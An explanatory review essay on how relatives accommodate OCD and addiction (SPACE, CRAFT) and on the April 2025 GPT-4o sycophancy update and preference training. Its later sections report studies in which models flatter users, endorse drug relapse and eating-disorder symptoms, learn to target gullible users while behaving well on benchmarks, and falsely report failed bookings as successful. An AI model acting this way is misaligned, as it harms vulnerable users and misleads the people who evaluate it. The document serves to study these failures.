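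Relatives also accommodate out of fear. In the studies that Pellegrini and colleagues combined, 42% of caregivers reported fearing, at least weekly, what would happen if they did not accommodate. Some people with OCD, especially children and adolescents, become aggressive when relatives refuse, and parents often give in to prevent an outburst. A father who has had a plate thrown at him for not answering a question may answer the next one to protect himself as well as to help, as the partner of a violent drinker might.

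Therapists accommodate too. Pellegrini and colleagues describe clinicians who avoid a patient's triggers to reduce distress or keep a good relationship, which can get in the way of exposure. Accommodation isn't mainly something women do, either. Studies with more men among the caregivers reported more waiting for compulsions and more help with rituals, though they didn't compare men and women within the same families. A flaw in one kind of relative therefore seems unlikely to explain accommodation. Philpot and colleagues treat it as a natural response to seeing someone you love in distress, and consider an older word for it, "collusion", somewhat insulting.

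Philpot and colleagues want families to replace reassurance with something at least as supportive that doesn't maintain the OCD, instead of simply refusing to reassure. When a woman asks her husband for the fifth time whether the chicken is cooked, she may want comfort from him as well as certainty. He can decline to inspect the chicken and still put an arm round her. The researchers distinguish safety-seeking behaviours, which try to prevent the feared event, from approach-supporting behaviours, which help the person face it. The same act can be either. The husband's company in the kitchen may help his wife cook meat for the first time in a year, but it becomes safety-seeking if she comes to believe that the food is safe only when he is there.

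### Treating children through their parents

The strongest test of whether relatives' behaviour matters comes from a programme called Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions (SPACE). The therapist meets the parents and never treats the child. *Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2025), a protocol for a Dutch study, sets out the 12 weekly sessions. Parents first discuss the child's problems and the reasons for the approach. They learn how to respond supportively, then go through all the ways they accommodate and choose one to change. They make a detailed plan and tell the child about it in a letter. They keep to the plan until they have reduced that accommodation, then choose another. Extra modules help parents deal with the child's reactions.

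A family might start with bedtime if, say, a mother lies beside her nine-year-old son every night until he falls asleep. In the letter she tells him that from Monday she will say goodnight and leave after ten minutes. The plan covers only what she will do, so it doesn't depend on the boy agreeing to be brave. She can follow it even if he cries or comes out onto the landing.

What she says also matters. A supportive response accepts the child's distress and expresses confidence that the child can cope. She might tell him, "I know this feels really scary, and I know you can handle it." If she only accepted his distress, she could seem to agree that there is something to be afraid of, and if she only expressed confidence, the boy might think she hadn't noticed how frightened he is. Unlike ordinary reassurance from a parent or a chatbot, this response doesn't tell him whether a burglar will come,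 so he still has to find out by getting through the night.

Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues (2020), in *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety*, compared SPACE with CBT in 124 children aged 7 to 14 with anxiety disorders. They randomly assigned 64 children to 12 sessions of SPACE and 60 to 12 sessions of CBT. According to Hicklin's *Supportive parenting can reduce child's anxiety*, an article from the US National Institutes of Health, the CBT therapists worked with the child, and the parents only received information about the therapy. Ninety-seven families (78%) finished the treatment and assessments, and dropout did not differ significantly between the groups.

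This was a noninferiority trial, which tests whether a treatment is worse than an established one by more than a margin set in advance. SPACE met this standard on ratings by independent evaluators, parents and children. Newswise's *New treatment for childhood anxiety works by changing parent behavior* (2020) reports that about 60% of children in each group no longer had an anxiety disorder afterwards, and that 87.5% of the SPACE group had improved, against 75.5% of the CBT group. The difference in improvement is weak evidence that SPACE is better, because the trial was designed to show that it was no worse than CBT.

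The result is impressive because no therapist treated the children in the SPACE group, so any benefit from SPACE must have come through their parents. But some of the children would have got better anyway, and the trial had no untreated group to show how many. The evidence that SPACE works therefore depends on other trials, in which children given CBT improved more than untreated children.

It is also unclear which part of SPACE helped the children. Parents cut back on accommodation, but they also learned to respond supportively and became less stressed. Accommodation fell in both groups, and by more with SPACE than with CBT, yet the children's anxiety improved by a similar amount. If accommodation were the main thing keeping the anxiety going, the larger drop might have brought a larger improvement, but the skills CBT teaches children could have made up the difference. A trial could test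 this more directly by teaching one group of parents only to respond supportively and another group to do that and cut back on accommodation.

Lebowitz, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues (2021), in *Moderators of response to child-based and parent-based child anxiety treatment*, tried to identify which children did better with which treatment. They gave a machine-learning program 39 measures taken before treatment, including how much the families accommodated, but the program did not pick out accommodation. This counts slightly against the theory, since families who accommodated most should have had the most to gain from SPACE. But with only 124 children, the analysis could easily have missed a real difference.

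The program did pick out parental negativity, which observers had rated while parent and child worked on a hard puzzle. On the parents' ratings, SPACE worked better for children who had more negative parents and higher levels of the hormone oxytocin, while CBT worked better for children with less negative parents. On the children's own ratings, CBT worked better for those who started out most anxious. By the parents' ratings, anxiety fell by 13.0 points in children who happened to get the treatment that suited them best and by 8.5 points in those who got the other one. By the children's ratings there was almost no difference, so clinicians shouldn't choose a treatment on this basis yet.

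Parenting stress fell in both groups in the trial, although twelve weeks of protest might be expected to exhaust parents. Some families may still have had very bad evenings early on that the average doesn't show, and those who dropped out may have had the worst of them.

The evidence is weaker for OCD itself, because the trial enrolled children whose main problem was an anxiety disorder. *Tele-SPACE* (2025) reports on 50 mothers of children with anxiety disorders, OCD or both, who took SPACE in groups by video. Afterwards the mothers accommodated less and rated their children as less anxious, but there was no comparison group. The Dutch study will apply SPACE to OCD in children and adolescents, one family at a time. The researchers will observe families for different lengths of time before treatment starts, and will record the main outcome three times a week. If each child begins to improve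 only after the parents start treatment, whenever that is, it will be much harder to argue that accommodation is merely a result of the illness.

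## Training relatives to stop enabling without confrontation

Community Reinforcement and Family Training (CRAFT) is a programme for relatives of people who drink heavily or use drugs and refuse treatment. Like SPACE, it works through the family. A therapist teaches the relative, usually a wife or mother, to change what happens at home when the person drinks or uses drugs and when they stay sober, none of which requires the person's agreement.

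CRAFT grew out of a treatment that Nate Azrin designed for drinkers themselves in the early 1970s. Azrin thought people would drink less if sober life were more rewarding, so therapists helped them find jobs, friends and pastimes that didn't involve alcohol. Meyers, Roozen and Smith (2011), in *The Community Reinforcement Approach*, describe how CRAFT applies the same idea to families. They define "enabling" as unintentionally reinforcing a relative's drinking. By that definition, a wife who cleans up after her husband is enabling him only if it makes him more likely to drink again, so the therapist has to find out how each act affects the drinking in that particular family.

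### Working out what the drinking does

CRAFT therapists use a functional assessment, which they call a functional analysis. Meyers and colleagues illustrate the drinker's version with a man who goes to the pub every day after work. Drinking relieves his stress, and his friends there laugh with him about his job. Jogging would not replace the laughter, so the therapist looks for another way for him to get it and asks what makes the job so stressful.

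In CRAFT the relative does the assessment for someone else. Suppose Paul drinks at home on weekday evenings, and his wife Karen sees a therapist. The therapist asks her about last Tuesday rather than about his drinking in general:

| Question | Karen's answer |
|---|---|
| What happened just before? | Paul came home tired at six, and she brought up an unpaid bill. |
| What was he probably feeling? | Tense and criticised. |
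| What did he do? | He drank six cans of beer between half past six and ten. |
| What did he get from it straight away? | He relaxed. She dropped the subject and watched television with him. |
| What did it cost him later? | He overslept, but she woke him and drove him to work, so he was on time. |
| When does he not drink? | On Thursdays, when he plays football with his brother. |

These answers suggest that drinking gets Paul out of a conversation about money and doesn't keep him from spending the evening with Karen. It causes him no trouble at work either, because she drives him there. This is guesswork, since Paul isn't in the room. Karen can test it by changing what she does and watching whether he drinks less.

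### Changing what follows

The therapist needs to know whether Paul might hurt her before she changes anything. Hellum, Bilberg and colleagues (2022), in *Primary Outcome from a cluster-randomized trial of three formats*, list the eight topics that CRAFT covers. One is learning to spot early signs of violence and making a safety plan, because some of the changes are meant to be unpleasant for the drinker. But Gray, Ivory and colleagues, in *Online community reinforcement and family training (CRAFT) for rural concerned significant others*, excluded anyone who had experienced violence from the person they were worried about, so their results can't show whether CRAFT is safe for someone like the woman in The Hospitalist's article, whose husband would hit her if she took away his bottle.

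If Karen is safe, she can start by rewarding sober evenings. Meyers and colleagues suggest that a wife in her position might tell her husband at breakfast that she loves watching their programmes together, that from now on she will do it only when he hasn't been drinking, and that she wants to support his sobriety. If he starts drinking that evening, she politely excuses herself and leaves the room without lecturing him. She watches with him again the next time he is sober. She has to be consistent, because staying when he pleads would teach him that pleading works.

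Karen also moves the talk about bills to Saturday morning, so that he can no longer avoid it by drinking. She stops driving him to work after he has been drinking and lets him explain to his manager why he is late. CRAFT calls this allowing natural consequences, but it doesn't require her to allow all of them. She would still call an ambulance if she couldn't wake him, and she might keep driving him to work if one more late arrival would mean losing the family's home.

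Gray and colleagues' version of CRAFT includes a separate functional assessment of healthy behaviour. For Paul, that would mean finding out why Thursdays go well. If he enjoys football mainly because he sees his brother, Karen could invite the brother round for dinner on a Tuesday.

The training also addresses the relative's own life. Meyers and colleagues describe a mother who has put off finishing her degree because she is preoccupied with her 19-year-old daughter's drug use. The therapist might help her sign up for one course and ask a neighbour to look in on the daughter during classes. The mother benefits from this even if her daughter never stops using drugs.

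The relative suggests treatment last. *The Community-Reinforcement Approach* explains that the therapist prepares the relative for the next time the drinker may be open to an offer of help. Paul might say one morning that he is sick of feeling like this. Karen can then tell him that she has already arranged for a clinic to see him that week. If he says no, she carries on as before and waits for another chance.

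### How often drinkers enter treatment

Miller et al. (1999), in *Engaging the unmotivated in treatment for alcohol problems*, randomly assigned 130 relatives of unmotivated problem drinkers to three kinds of counselling, each with 12 hours of contact. One group learned CRAFT. Another prepared for a Johnson intervention, in which the family meets to confront the drinker. Counsellors encouraged the rest to get involved in Al-Anon, a fellowship for drinkers' families. The drinker entered treatment in 64% of cases with CRAFT, 30% with the Johnson intervention and 13% with Al-Anon.

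The Johnson intervention did badly mainly because 70% of the relatives decided not to hold the meeting. Among those who went ahead, 75% got the drinker into treatment. Confrontation may work for families who are willing to try it, although those families may have had more cooperative drinkers to begin with. The comparison is also a little unfair to Al-Anon. Archer, Harwood and colleagues (2020) point out in *Community reinforcement and family training and rates of treatment entry* that Al-Anon asks relatives to accept that they are powerless to change the drinker, so it isn't trying to get anyone into treatment.

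The relatives' own functioning and the quality of their relationships improved by similar amounts in all three groups. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show whether the counselling caused this improvement. Gray and colleagues provide better evidence from a trial that randomly assigned 126 relatives in rural Australia to either six online sessions of CRAFT or a waiting list with reading material. Afterwards the CRAFT group was less depressed and more satisfied with life, though the result for depression only just reached statistical significance.

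Archer and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of CRAFT with 691 relatives. In the randomised comparisons, people with an addiction were about twice as likely to enter treatment when their relatives received CRAFT as when they received the alternative (rate ratio 2.04). The ratio was 2.35 for alcohol and drugs but 0.98, or no benefit, for gambling. The reviewers rated 12 of the 14 studies as weak. The gambling studies mostly gave relatives a workbook instead of a therapist, and none offered the gambler treatment from the same team, so gambling itself may not be the reason CRAFT didn't help.

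Two more recent European trials have weakened the case for CRAFT. *Community Reinforcement and Family Training versus counselling for parents* (Siljeholm, Edvardsson and colleagues, 2024) studied 113 parents in Stockholm whose young adult children were using alcohol or drugs hazardously and refusing treatment. With CRAFT, 33% of the children entered treatment, compared with 31% with ordinary manual-based counselling. The researchers stopped recruiting early because an interim analysis showed no difference. Parents in both groups reported that their children were using less, but were no less depressed, anxious or stressed themselves.

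Hellum and colleagues ran the other trial at 18 public treatment centres in Denmark, with 249 relatives. After three months, 29% of those who had received CRAFT from a therapist reported that the drinker had entered treatment, compared with 15% of those who had received only a self-help book that taught CRAFT. The difference may be real, but it was not statistically significant, and 40% of the relatives didn't complete the follow-up. The trial also compared two ways of delivering CRAFT, rather than CRAFT with something else.

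Several things may explain why the early American results were better. The Danish relatives had only six sessions, and treatment in Denmark is free and easy to get, so many of the drinkers who could be persuaded may already have entered it. CRAFT's creator also supervised the therapists in several of the American studies, which may have improved the therapy or made the results look better than other clinics could expect.

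Drinkers may enter treatment just as often when relatives learn only part of CRAFT. Archer and colleagues describe a trial in which 63% of drinkers entered treatment after relatives took a shortened version, without the sessions on their own wellbeing, against 62% with the full programme. In the studies they reviewed, "entering treatment" meant attending at least one session, usually according to the relative, so it doesn't show that the drinker stopped drinking. CRAFT probably gets more drinkers into treatment than confrontation, which most families abandon, but it may do no better than other good counselling.

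A further analysis of the Danish trial suggests that relatives don't need to act in secret. In *Potential factors affecting the impact of community reinforcement and family training*, Hellum, Bilberg and colleagues (2024) found that the odds of a drinker entering treatment were more than twice as high when the drinker knew that the relative was getting help. This is only a correlation, and relatives may be more open with drinkers who are already considering change. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how many drinkers knew, so other researchers should check the result before anyone relies on it.

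### Criticism and relapse

Families who hear that they have been enabling someone may decide to get tough. Research on expressed emotion suggests that this could backfire. High expressed emotion means that a relative is critical, hostile or emotionally over-involved, not that they show a lot of feeling. In the standard method, an interviewer talks to the relative alone about the patient, and raters score the recording for tone as well as content. "He sleeps until noon" might count as criticism if the relative says it with contempt, but not if they say it with a shrug.

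*Expressed Emotion and Psychiatric Relapse* (Butzlaff and Hooley, 1998) combined 27 studies of people with schizophrenia and found a correlation of about 0.30 between high expressed emotion in the family and relapse, roughly the difference between relapse rates of 65% and 35%. The link was stronger for mood disorders and eating disorders. *Expressed Emotion and Relapse in Alcoholic Patients* (O'Farrell, Hooley and colleagues, 1998) found that patients whose spouses had high expressed emotion relapsed sooner and drank on more days over the following year.

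Some of this could be reverse causation, since a patient who is getting worse gives relatives more to criticise. But in schizophrenia, family programmes that teach relatives about the illness and help them respond more calmly have reduced relapse in randomised trials. These programmes also help in other ways, such as keeping patients on their medication, so reduced criticism may explain only part of the benefit.

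Over-involvement includes extreme self-sacrifice and overprotection, such as giving up a job to watch over an adult son, and it overlaps with accommodation. Harshness and accommodation can therefore occur together, rather than being opposite ends of one scale. For example, a father can shout at his son for being lazy and still pay the son's rent.

Not all criticism does harm. In *Expressed Emotion and Behavior Therapy Outcome* (1999), Chambless and Steketee followed people in exposure-based therapy for OCD or agoraphobia. Patients with hostile relatives were more likely to drop out and did worse. But once the researchers accounted for hostility, patients whose relatives were more critical did better. Criticism such as "You didn't do your exposure practice today" is about something the patient did and can change, whereas a hostile remark such as "You're hopeless" rejects the patient. A relative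 who stops criticising altogether to be kind may be giving up something useful.

Research on counsellors also favours warmth. In *Confrontation in Addiction Treatment*, Miller and White found no clinical trial in four decades that showed confrontational counselling to be effective, and several that showed harm, especially to more vulnerable people. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* describes a study of nine counsellors who gave the same behavioural therapy for problem drinking. Supervisors ranked the counsellors by empathy, and the ranking accounted for about two thirds of the variation in how much clients drank six months later. With only nine counsellors, that figure could easily be too high. A counsellor who sees someone for an hour a week is also in a very different position from a wife.

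Couples therapy for addiction shows how partners can discuss drinking without constant criticism. O'Farrell and Fals-Stewart's *Behavioral Couples Therapy for Alcoholism and Drug Abuse* recommends a daily "sobriety contract", in which the drinker states an intention to stay sober that day and the partner thanks them for the effort. The couple agree not to discuss past drinking or fears about future drinking at home, because those arguments can trigger a relapse. They save these subjects for the weekly session, where a therapist can help. In one example, Jack still suspects that his wife Mary is smoking marijuana because her urine tests keep coming back positive. The therapist explains that the drug can stay in the body for some time, and after a few weeks the tests are negative.

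### When disagreement helps

Psychologists who study ordinary couples have asked whether people should confront a partner or keep the peace. In *Regulating Partners in Intimate Relationships* (2009), Overall and colleagues filmed 61 couples discussing things they wanted to change about each other, then followed them for a year. Some people were direct, either explaining the problem and proposing solutions or blaming and making demands. Others were gentle and indirect, for example using humour or playing the problem down. Directness seemed less successful than the gentle approach at the time, but only directness predicted more change over the year, according to the partner who was supposed to change.

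Whether directness helps depends on how serious the problem is. McNulty and Russell (2010), in *When "Negative" Behaviors Are Positive*, followed two groups of newlyweds. Among couples with minor problems, those who blamed each other and made demands became less satisfied over time. Among couples with severe problems, the same behaviour predicted more stable satisfaction, apparently because the problems improved. Vague hostility, such as sarcasm or hinting, didn't have this benefit, perhaps because it doesn't tell a partner exactly what to change.

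Being generous can also let a serious problem continue. In *The Dark Side of Forgiveness* (2011), McNulty followed newlyweds for four years. Psychological and physical aggression declined among the partners of less forgiving spouses but stayed about the same among the partners of more forgiving ones. This doesn't make victims responsible for the aggression, and forgiveness was not randomly assigned. But the finding casts doubt on the idea that patience alone will change a partner's behavior.

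The effect of opposition also depends on the person receiving it. *Adding Insult to Injury* (Baker and McNulty, 2015) found that opposition from a partner tended to motivate people with few symptoms of depression to work on a problem, but to discourage people with more symptoms. Similarly, the review *What Type of Communication during Conflict Is Beneficial for Intimate Relationships?* (Overall and McNulty, 2017) concludes that direct opposition helps when a problem is serious and the partner is able to change. Affection and validation work better when the problem is minor or can't be fixed, or when the partner is too defensive or insecure to respond.

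This makes it hard to advise relatives of people with addictions. Drinking is often a serious problem, which favours directness, but many heavy drinkers are also depressed, which favours gentleness. The couples in these studies were mostly newlyweds or dating, not people living with addiction, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to addiction. Still, they count equally against a supporter who never disagrees and one who always does, whether a spouse or an AI designed to challenge its users.

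A good supporter would be warm towards Paul whether or not he had been drinking, but would save some pleasures, such as a shared evening, for when he was sober. Karen would tell him plainly, on a Saturday morning, that his drinking frightens her and that she won't cover for him at work. She would choose her words more carefully if he were depressed, and put her own safety first if he were violent.

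Karen also has to know whether Paul has been drinking. She can smell beer on him and count the cans, so she can tell which evenings to reward. A gambler's wife may not know whether he placed a bet that afternoon, and Archer and colleagues suggest this as one reason CRAFT has not worked for gambling. A supporter who hears only what the person chooses to tell them could easily reward the wrong evening.

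## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and training on user approval

ChatGPT receives only what Paul types, so it cannot check how many cans are in his kitchen. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, rarely learns what he does next, but it can learn whether he liked a reply, because users can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update trained partly on those clicks. The new version was so agreeable that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

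### What went wrong in April

GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of the company's two accounts, blames the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal, a score that training tries to raise, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thinks the clicks probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

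This is OpenAI's own early diagnosis. Neither account describes retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to see whether the flattery went away. The shorter account also describes such data as a normal part of training, so it is unclear how much the update increased that data's influence.

Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not call it sycophantic. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good results and released the update because users liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

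OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI acknowledged that, besides complimenting users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder wrote that they embraced hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations to celebrate this. ChatGPT provided them, which went further than telling someone that a habit is not that bad, because it praised the symptom. But the tester was not ill, and OpenAI did not estimate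 in either of its accounts how many real users the update harmed.

### How preference training works

To train ChatGPT, OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text, then trains it on examples of good replies. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to many prompts, OpenAI scores them using reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

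One of these signals usually comes from a reward model, a separate model that predicts which replies people will prefer. Raters compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give each reply a score. The usual formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, turns the scores into a prediction:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is a logistic function. The chance is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A is one point ahead, and 88% if A is two points ahead. The developer adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The formula uses only the choices, so choosing a reply because it seemed accurate counts the same as choosing it because it was comforting.

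The language model then learns to write replies with high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from how it behaved before. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this process:

new chance of a reply ∝ old chance × e^(β × score)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so after multiplying, the chances have to be rescaled to add up to 100%. The number β is the strength of training. When β is zero, nothing changes, and as it grows, more of the probability goes to the highest-scoring replies.

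### A soothing reply with a delayed cost

Suppose a man who has been sober for three months writes to a model that he has had a terrible day and that one beer surely can't hurt. The model might give a soothing reply, saying that he has earned it and that one beer won't undo three months, or a candid one, with sympathy, a reminder that he gave the same reason before his last relapse, and a suggestion that he ring his brother. Before training, the model gives the soothing reply 30% of the time.

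Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a soothing reply to a candid one. To match that preference, the soothing reply must score about 0.41 points higher, the natural logarithm of 60/40. Suppose it also makes a relapse more likely, and the average harm is worth 1 point on the same scale. The raters never see the following week, so the harm doesn't affect their choices. If they could see the harm, the soothing reply would score 0.59 points lower than the candid one, and only about 36% would choose it.

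| Strength of training (β) | Soothing replies, if raters see only the reply | Soothing replies, if raters also see the following week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 19% |
| 5 | 76% | 2% |
| 10 | 96% | under 1% |

These invented numbers illustrate how training can exaggerate a preference. Four in ten raters preferred the candid reply, but with strong training the model almost never gives it.

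Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured a delayed harm of this kind in a shopping task. They trained one chatbot on ratings that another language model gave straight after the conversation, and a second chatbot on ratings given after that model had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. They then recruited 200 people to shop with one chatbot or the other. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about the products' features, which were hidden.

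| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' rating straight away (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Shoppers' rating once they knew the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would have slightly preferred the worse chatbot. But the shoppers discovered their mistake within minutes, and it usually came from a false statement about a product. Someone who drinks after a soothing reply may not suffer harm until weeks later, and may never connect it to the reply. A relapse would also be much harder to simulate than the purchase of a disappointing television.

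### When training favours agreement

Preference training doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues show that, when training is light, the direction depends on whether agreeable replies score higher on average than replies that correct the user. Training may not increase agreement even if most raters mildly prefer it. Suppose that in nine comparisons out of ten, raters choose the agreeable reply 55% of the time, but in the tenth, where that reply is appalling, they choose it only 1% of the time. Because the scores are on a logarithmic scale, the tenth comparison outweighs the other nine, and training reduces agreement. Under strong training, a few agreeable replies with extremely high scores can make the model more agreeable instead.

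Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers made a model write several replies and keep the one with the highest score, it became more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher and less so on the others. The study covers factual questions, where raters can check who is right, so it doesn't show how often reward models favour comforting replies over candid ones when someone wants a drink.

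Shapira and colleagues also suggest that models will become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply, because that person holds any mistaken belief the prompt expresses, while a paid rater may not. They have not tested this prediction, but it would apply to training on thumbs-up clicks. Such training is also more like family life, because the person who gets the comfort is the one who rewards it.

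They propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. They prove that, in theory, a penalty of the right size stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible. In practice, the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a reply endorses a false belief only by leaving things out. The penalty would also miss much of what relatives do for people with OCD. The mother who tells her daughter that the door handle is clean is right, so the penalty would not apply to her reassurance.

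### Training on simulated users

A few months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a developer trains a model to please its users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process.

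In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for people who were tempted to drink, gamble, steal or do something else harmful, and who gave high ratings to replies that supported the idea. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging them to do it. The conference version by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) includes a chef who is nervous about a food critic's visit. He has promised his wife to stay off heroin after an overdose, and asks whether a small amount would be all right for one night. The trained model tells him it is a great idea. Live Science's *'Meth is what makes you able to do your job'* describes a similar reply to Pedro, a fictional taxi driver who had given up methamphetamine and was suffering from withdrawal.

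In these runs every user rewarded bad advice, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a mixture of users, most of whom gave higher ratings to sensible replies. Notes in the model's memory described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to give them harmful advice and to behave well with everyone else. For example, the researchers gave it a message from a man who had shouted at his staff and his wife, and changed only the notes about his character. The model offered to help the independent version explore the causes of his anger. It told the gullible version that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

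The model also learned to use other clues, such as a liking for red in users' notes, when these marked who was susceptible. In another test, half the users were susceptible, but neither the notes nor the opening messages showed which ones, so the model had to rely on users' replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. A model that cannot reliably identify vulnerable people may therefore also harm some people who are not vulnerable.

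*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, the researchers' summary of their work, argues that the number of susceptible users may matter more than their share of all users, since a model needs only enough examples to learn from. Among 500 million weekly users, even a tiny share would provide many examples.

Standard tests missed the problem. On one sycophancy benchmark, the model scored 0.14 before training and 0.13 after training with 2% susceptible users. The benchmark questions didn't resemble messages from those users, so they didn't trigger the harmful behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training data lowered the score to 0.06 in the version where every user was susceptible, but did little to stop the bad advice. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In a booking task, however, filtering replaced one deception,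 claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, with another, talking users out of wanting to book. Live Science presents safety training and filtering as the researchers' recommendations, although the researchers found that both could backfire.

The model's written reasoning also changed. When the researchers asked it to reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, the prompt stated that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die from taking methamphetamine, and the reasoning still concluded that taking it was in the user's interest. As with the beliefs of drinkers' partners, it is hard to tell whether the reasoning causes the behaviour or merely excuses it. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

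These experiments show what training on approval can produce, but not how often real products develop the same behavior. The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad advice. Results were similar for models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The GPT-4o update later showed that a company can release a sycophantic model after training it partly on users' clicks. OpenAI did not report that the model had singled out susceptible people, but its tests would probably not have detected this.

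### What developers have changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users like the model. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, listen more to its expert testers, and let some users try new versions early. The change to blocking releases matters most, because in April the testers' unease was not formal grounds for stopping the update. But OpenAI made these promises within days of the failure. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), a list of questions for AI companies, asks what they have actually changed in their training data and tests.

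Some people doubt that better tests are enough. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, as calling any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes the training of a chatbot in commercial use. The developers built models to predict thumbs-up clicks but found them unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often skipped the button when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and clicked it once they had a concrete answer, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and good wishes, which rewarded flattery. For someone with a drinking problem, a clarifying question might be the most useful part of the conversation, since a functional assessment consists mostly of such questions.

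The developers now use the predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. This is safer, but choosing the best-scoring reply still favours whatever kind of reply the predictions rate highly. If the model that gives the sober man a soothing reply 30% of the time writes four replies, and soothing replies always outscore candid ones, there is a 76% chance that a soothing reply ranks first. The other scores would have to counteract this.

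Researchers have also started to test manipulation on real people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) builds on tests that Google first released with its Gemini 3 Pro model. It covers public policy, finance and health, with participants in the US, the UK and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people change their beliefs or decisions. Such tests avoid the weakness of simulated users, but researchers would need to follow participants for much longer to detect enabling.

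### Taking GPT-4o away

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Many users protested, including some who felt they had lost a friend, and within days the company brought the model back for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and users protested again.

The protests fit the prediction that withdrawing accommodation brings protest at first, but they are not evidence that improvement follows. To test that, researchers would have to check how the same people were sleeping, coping and getting on with their friends some months later, and compare them with similar people who kept the model. OpenAI could have made this easier by retiring GPT-4o on different, randomly assigned dates for different users.

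It is also unclear whether users lost an accommodating chatbot or swapped one for another. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* examined Reddit posts from July to December 2025, a period that includes the first removal. Users disagreed about which versions were sycophantic. One complained that GPT-4o had convinced people they were geniuses. Another, who had anxiety, thought GPT-5 agreed with everything. When this user asked for illness statistics, which tended to make the anxiety spiral, GPT-5 supplied them without question and offered to do more. If the replacement also accommodates, people may suffer the distress of losing the old model without any of the benefit.

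OpenAI's withdrawal of the model in August was also very different from SPACE, in which parents explain their plan first and give up one accommodation at a time. OpenAI changed the model's personality and abilities all at once, then gave way to protests within days. By the logic of CRAFT, giving way could teach users that protesting works, though it may also have been a reasonable response to people who had lost something they valued. A gradual, well-explained change might still have helped any users who got worse.

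### A relative's relief and a model's reward

High scores reinforce a model's soothing replies much as relief reinforces a wife's habit of calling her husband's employer to cover for his drinking. But the wife also sees the hangover, pays the bills and may eventually decide that covering for him isn't working. Training on immediate ratings includes no such later evidence unless the developer collects it, as Liang and colleagues tried to do with simulated outcomes. A relative's relief also depends on their own distress, which therapy can reduce. Reducing distress wouldn't make a model less agreeable, because its tendency to agree comes from the scores, which the developer can change directly.

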